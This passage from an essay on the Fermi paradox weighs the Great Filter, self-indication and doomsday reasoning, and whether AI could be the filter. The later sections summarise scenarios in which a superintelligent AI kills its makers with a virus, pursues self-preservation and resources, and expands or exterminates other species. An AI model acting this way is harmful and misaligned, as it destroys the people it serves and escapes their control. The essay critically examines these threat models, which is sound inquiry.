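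Wilman and colleagues go through the candidates. The Earth has had plenty of liquid water for over 4 billion years and life for over 3.8 billion, so life may have started easily. Drake also argued from life's early start, and the argument is no stronger here. If the Earth is habitable for five billion years, a hard first step would still finish within 200 million years about 15 percent of the time if there are four hard steps, and about 30 percent of the time if there are nine. They also describe the "Gaian bottleneck", the hypothesis that a young planet soon becomes uninhabitable unless life takes hold early and helps to regulate the climate. If that is right, life started early on every planet that has observers.

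It is harder to tell whether photosynthesis was a filter. Bostrom rules it out because he says it evolved several times, whereas Wilman and colleagues say its key machinery evolved only once, though very early. The most popular candidate is the complex cell. Oxygen accumulated about 2.4 billion years ago, and the first fossils of complex cells are some 600 million years younger. All plants, animals and fungi descend from one complex-celled ancestor. But some biologists doubt that the origin of complex cells was so special.

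Another objection is that Hanson's list follows a single path, when evolution might have reached intelligence by many others. *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) gives a mathematical argument that this objection fails. Wilman and colleagues raise the possibility that most paths lead away from technology, which would itself be an early filter.

There are several reasonable candidates for an early filter, but no one has shown that any of them is hard enough to explain the silence. Hanson stresses that even if life evolved only once per galaxy, we would still have to explain why no one has arrived from the other galaxies.

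### Aliens that arrive soon after their light

In 2021 Hanson proposed a model that changes this last question. He divides civilizations into quiet ones, which die out or settle down, and "grabby" ones, which spread at close to the speed of light and transform everything they reach. A grabby civilization would look like an expanding sphere. Aaronson explains that we couldn't see it until its light reached us, and by then the sphere itself would be nearly here.

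If a civilization a billion light years away expanded at 99 percent of the speed of light, we would have about ten million years between first seeing it and meeting it. Before that period we would see nothing, and after it there might be no one like us left to look. Observers like us should therefore usually expect silence, even if grabby civilizations are fairly common. At half the speed of light, though, we would have a billion years to watch them coming, so this explanation works only if they expand very fast.

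Hanson also uses the model to explain why we appeared so early. The universe is less than 14 billion years old, and small stars will shine for trillions of years. If planets around those stars can support life, most chances for a civilization to evolve still lie ahead. Grabby civilizations would impose a deadline, because a species like ours can't evolve in a region they have already taken.

This model still includes the hard steps, and it doesn't resolve the puzzle about our own galaxy. A commenter on Aaronson's blog objected that the Milky Way is only about 100,000 light years across, so any grabby civilization that arose here more than a few million years ago should have reached us. The model can explain why we see no one in distant galaxies, but there must still be few or no grabby civilizations in ours.

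Hanson also takes as given that our experiences are outside the spheres, although Aaronson notes that there would probably be trillions of times more experiences inside them than outside. Gott would treat our being outside as evidence that hardly anyone ever expands.

### Does our own existence count as evidence?

Self-indication is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The physicist Ken Olum uses it in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) to cancel Leslie's doomsday argument. In Bostrom's example of 200 billion or 200 trillion humans, your birth rank is 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total. But Olum argues that you were 1,000 times as likely to exist under the larger total, because it includes 1,000 times as many people. The two factors cancel, so the optimist who started with a 5 percent probability of the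 smaller total still ends with 5 percent.

Olum defends the rule with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie would say that heads is now 99 percent likely, since under tails you would probably have had a higher number. Olum says it is still 50 percent, because you should have started out thinking tails much more likely. He compares you with someone an experimenter has picked at random from a large pool. Being picked is evidence that the experimenter needed a lot of people. Leslie's answer would follow only if the experimenter had guaranteed you a place in advance, and she could not have done that for everyone in the thousand rooms.

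Katja Grace (2010) undercuts this relief by applying the same rule to Hanson's filter in a student thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. An early filter leaves few civilizations at our stage, while a late one lets many get this far before stopping them. Grace's blog post *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* considers three possible worlds that differ only in where the filter lies. If they start out equally likely, self-indication favours the world with the most observers like us, which is the one with the filter ahead of us.

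In the four-case example, the cases with 1,000 other civilizations contain 1,001 at our stage instead of one, so they get 1,001 times the weight. Once we account for the silence, the case of many civilizations that almost never expand has a probability of more than 99 percent. Our chance of expanding falls from 21 percent to about 0.2 percent, although we have observed nothing new. Hanson, who had earlier used self-indication, reported Grace's result in a post called *Very Bad News*.

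The main objection to self-indication is that it favours large populations without limit. Bostrom imagines physicists about to test two theories of the universe, one implying a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Most people find this absurd. Grace's argument uses the same kind of reasoning to all but rule out an early filter before anyone has studied the biology.

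*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that giving up the rule causes problems too, since anyone who does so must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* keeps the rule but tries to avoid Grace's conclusion. It agrees that self-indication counts overwhelmingly against very large early filters, but holds that the possibility that we live in a simulation weakens the case for a late one.

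Grace also tested self-sampling and a third principle, and accepts that at most one of the three can be correct. Self-indication and the third principle both reliably imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction. Self-sampling usually implies this too, but it depends on some of the assumptions.

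## Could AI be the reason no one is out there?

If a late filter is a destructive technology, as Bostrom suspects, AI is an obvious candidate. Several writers have proposed it, though Poundstone does not seem to be one of them.

### What Poundstone says about AI

Poundstone sees AI as one of the dangers that make even odds of humanity surviving another 760 years look rather good. According to *The Doomsday Calculation by William Poundstone* (2023), a review on the blog Antick Musings, the last section of the book is about AI and clearly explains what various people think and fear. Poundstone treats the doomsday argument similarly, and the RealClearBooks reviewer found him persuasive for one view and then for its opposite. In a Goodreads review of the book, David Wineberg took away a gloomier message, that AI could run us off the planet and that many people in the business worry about it.

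The blog's reviewer thought the worriers were making a "bold assumption", because the AI of 2023 produced text on request and did not direct itself. This objection has dated quickly. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mentions an "unsettling" hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack was powered by language models.

Poundstone's most ominous remark is that the "singularity" "could be another name for doomsday". Poundstone is using the word as the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann did, for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. People now usually use it for a point at which AI improves itself faster than anyone can follow. At the end of the book, Poundstone also calls the singularity "a boundary of the reference class". The list of humans might then end because our successors no longer belong on it, even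 if no one dies.

Poundstone doesn't identify AI as the Great Filter in any of these remarks. Even when he suggests that older civilizations may have advanced themselves to extinction, he doesn't name AI as the cause.

Bostrom has written at length about the dangers of AI, but his estimate of a three in four chance of long-term survival, which Poundstone reports, leaves out Leslie's doomsday shift. If long-term survival means 1,000 times as many people as early extinction, as in Bostrom's example, the shift would change the odds of survival from 3:1 to 3:1,000, lowering the probability from 75 percent to 0.3 percent.

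### The case for AI as a late filter

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), Bailey, a data scientist at the US National Intelligence University, arrives at AI by ruling out other candidates. Bailey thinks a rare origin of life would make the Earth implausibly special. Natural disasters are too infrequent, since a 2019 study put the annual chance that they wipe us out below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, and we have lived with them for decades. That leaves newer technologies that are harder to control, above all AI.

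He gives three reasons to think AI could be deadly. First, an advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species, and the Neanderthals did badly after they met us. The other two reasons come from Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not share our values. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Two species that need the same resources are likely to conflict.

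The first step of the elimination is mistaken because every observer lives on a planet where life began, so our own case doesn't show that life is common. An early filter is still possible, and it would explain the silence without AI.

Bailey also appeals to Leslie's doomsday argument. He starts with even odds that the total number of humans will be 100 billion or a quintillion, and finds that the probability of the larger total falls to 0.1 percent. But he calculates with 100 trillion as the larger total; a quintillion would give a probability of one in ten million. The argument counts against a vast human future whatever might prevent it, so it gives no particular reason to suspect AI.

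Unlike Bailey, Garrett (2024) gives a figure for L, a civilization's detectable lifespan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, assumes that other civilizations arise in our galaxy and that they all develop AI early. AI needs mainly data and computing power, while spaceflight is limited by energy and materials. He therefore expects superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, to arrive well before any colony on another planet can support itself.

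In the meantime, a single disaster can kill everyone, and Garrett describes two. Rival powers might hand military decisions to AI, and a conflict might escalate into a nuclear war that destroys both the biological civilization and its machines. Or a superintelligence might decide its makers are a nuisance and release a lethal virus. Garrett estimates that L is about 100 to 200 years if almost every civilization ends in one of these ways. He takes 0.1 for the astronomical factors of the Drake equation and an optimistic 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology together. That gives 0.01 new civilizations a year, so N is 0.01 × L, or one or two civilizations in the galaxy at any time.

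Garrett points out that this is consistent with the failure of radio searches, but much longer lifespans are too. If L were 10,000 years, Drake's usual figure, the same equation would give 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars. A search of 1,000 stars would have a one-in-a-million chance of including one. The estimate of 100 to 200 years depends entirely on a judgment about how soon AI will arrive and how slowly we will settle other planets. L could also be short without extinction. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) attributes SETI's narrow detection window to accelerating technology, which could make a civilization hard to detect while it is still thriving.

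The absence of visitors is much harder to attribute to AI. At a rate of 0.01 a year, the galaxy would have produced 50 million civilizations in the last five billion years. To explain why none of them has filled the galaxy, AI would have to stop practically every one. Even if it destroyed 90 percent of them, five million would survive.

### Wouldn't we see the AI?

*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) quotes Hanson as writing that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An AI that kills its makers and then spreads visibly through space has passed through the Great Filter, even though its makers have not. Katja Grace made this point in 2010, and Lewis recommends her fuller treatment.

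This problem is especially awkward for Bailey. He thinks AI is dangerous because almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources, but this is also a reason to expect it to leave its home planet. Garrett grants that a machine civilization would be particularly well suited to spreading through the galaxy. His nuclear war scenario avoids the problem because the war destroys the machines too, but his virus scenario does not.

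Lewis concludes that the more confident you are that the filter is late, the less you should believe that expanding AI is our main danger. If the filter is late, many civilizations have reached our stage, yet we see none of their AIs. If you are confident that expanding AI is the main danger, you should think that few civilizations get this far.

The earlier four-case example also works if 0.5 or 0.001 is the chance that a civilization builds an AI that destroys it and then expands. As before, silence lowers our own risk of that fate only from 25 percent to 21 percent, because we may be alone. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the silence as a reason for calm, but only if we are not the only ones like us.

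The reassurance is much stronger if we accept self-indication, which Grace used to argue that the filter is probably ahead of us. In the example, the risk from expanding AI falls to about 0.2 percent, but only because self-indication makes it nearly certain that many civilizations have reached our stage and that something else stopped them without leaving a visible trace.

Lewis is careful not to conclude that AI is safe. If a planet had one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life had one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, the filter would be almost entirely behind us, but AI would still probably kill us.

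### What kind of AI would leave the sky silent?

For AI to be the filter, it has to destroy its makers and then fail, stop or stay quiet.

*AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that most unfriendly AIs may be unstable. An AI might have goals that contradict each other, or that stop making sense once it learns more about the world. Such faults are possible, but in almost every case the AI would have to work well enough to defeat an entire civilization and then break down before it launched a single successful probe. Garrett's war makes this timing more plausible, since military AI would not have to be superintelligent to help start one. But the war would have to kill everyone in nearly every case, because survivors could rebuild within a few thousand years.

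An AI might also have no use for other stars. In the comments on *Note that AI is certainly not a great filter*, one commenter argues that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, so almost every advanced AI would expand at close to the speed of light. Another replies that an AI has a reason to save energy only if a shortage would limit what it can achieve. An AI built only to keep its own reward signal at the maximum, for example, might need very little. The reply shows that some AIs would stay at home, but AI could be the Great Filter only if almost all of them did. Even an AI that had reached its maximum reward might send out probes to guard against future threats.

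Or AIs may expand without attracting attention. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), independent researcher Ivliev discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that civilizations may leave their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that such an AI would still have good reasons to send out probes, such as scientific observation and preserving copies of its knowledge in case of disaster.

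It would also take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. No telescope would detect such a civilization from a distance, but Ivliev argues that we should expect to find its artefacts in or near the solar system. He infers from their absence that no old civilization within reach ever developed a self-extending industry in space. This inference is weaker than the one from missing Dyson spheres, since a 10-kilogram object among the asteroids would be very easy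 to miss.

Bailey describes a darker version of quiet expansion, in which one AI moves through the cosmos and exterminates any biological species that reveals itself. This would explain why nobody transmits, but not why an AI in search of resources would wait for a signal before taking the asteroid belt.

An AI that spread at nearly the speed of light would, like Hanson's grabby civilizations, be hard to see before it arrived. But being hard to see can't explain why no such AI has filled our galaxy.

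### What are the chances in the next ten years?

The Copernican method also gives a probability that humanity will end in the next decade. If something has lasted for t, the chance that it ends within a further r is r/(t + r). Measured in births, t is 100 billion and r is 1.3 billion (ten years at 130 million a year). Measured in years, t is 200,000 and r is 10.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a very different personal estimate: a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his post on X: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

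| Estimate | Causes included | Chance of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, counting years | All | 0.005% |
| Gott's rule, counting births | All | 1.3% |
| Hubinger | AI only | More than 10% |

Hubinger's figure covers only the danger from AI, yet it is more than seven times the higher of Gott's two. If the risk stayed at 10 percent a decade, we would reach a 50 percent chance of extinction in about 66 years instead of 760. But the risk could be highest while AI is new and fall later, so a 10 percent risk this decade is compatible with Bostrom's three in four.

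Gott's rule doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause, an advantage that would matter if the singularity is as unpredictable as Poundstone says. But it would give the same 1.3 percent if no one had ever invented AI, so we can't use it to judge whether AI is dangerous. The timing is also a problem, because we are seeing AI arrive and so, like Gott's wedding guests, may be here at a special moment.

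Gott lets specific information override his rule, as he did with Bill Clinton's term limit, so good evidence about AI should replace the 1.3 percent. It is much less clear that Hubinger's estimate is good evidence.

In a 2022 exercise, 169 experts and forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The answers ran from 0 to about 75 percent, and the highest median for any group was 4.75 percent. Shendruk calls such numbers "a hunch with a percent sign", because AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past rate to base them on. Harford, an economist, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who considers 10 percent "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Forecasts are usually tested by setting a deadline and waiting, but nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

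These are good reasons to distrust both the precision of the 10 percent and a confident 0.1 percent. They don't make Gott's figure any more relevant, whereas Hubinger's judgment at least concerns AI.

Harford also doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI. He describes planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes or laptops would supply it, so an accurate forecast would not have helped them.

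He is more interested in a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chances of AI disasters of different sizes. Their estimate of the chance that AI kills about a billion people is below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. The 2050 estimate would include human extinction by 2036, so if these estimates are right, Hubinger's figure is at least twice as high as it should be. The project also covers disasters that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and those forecasts can be checked because humanity would survive such disasters.
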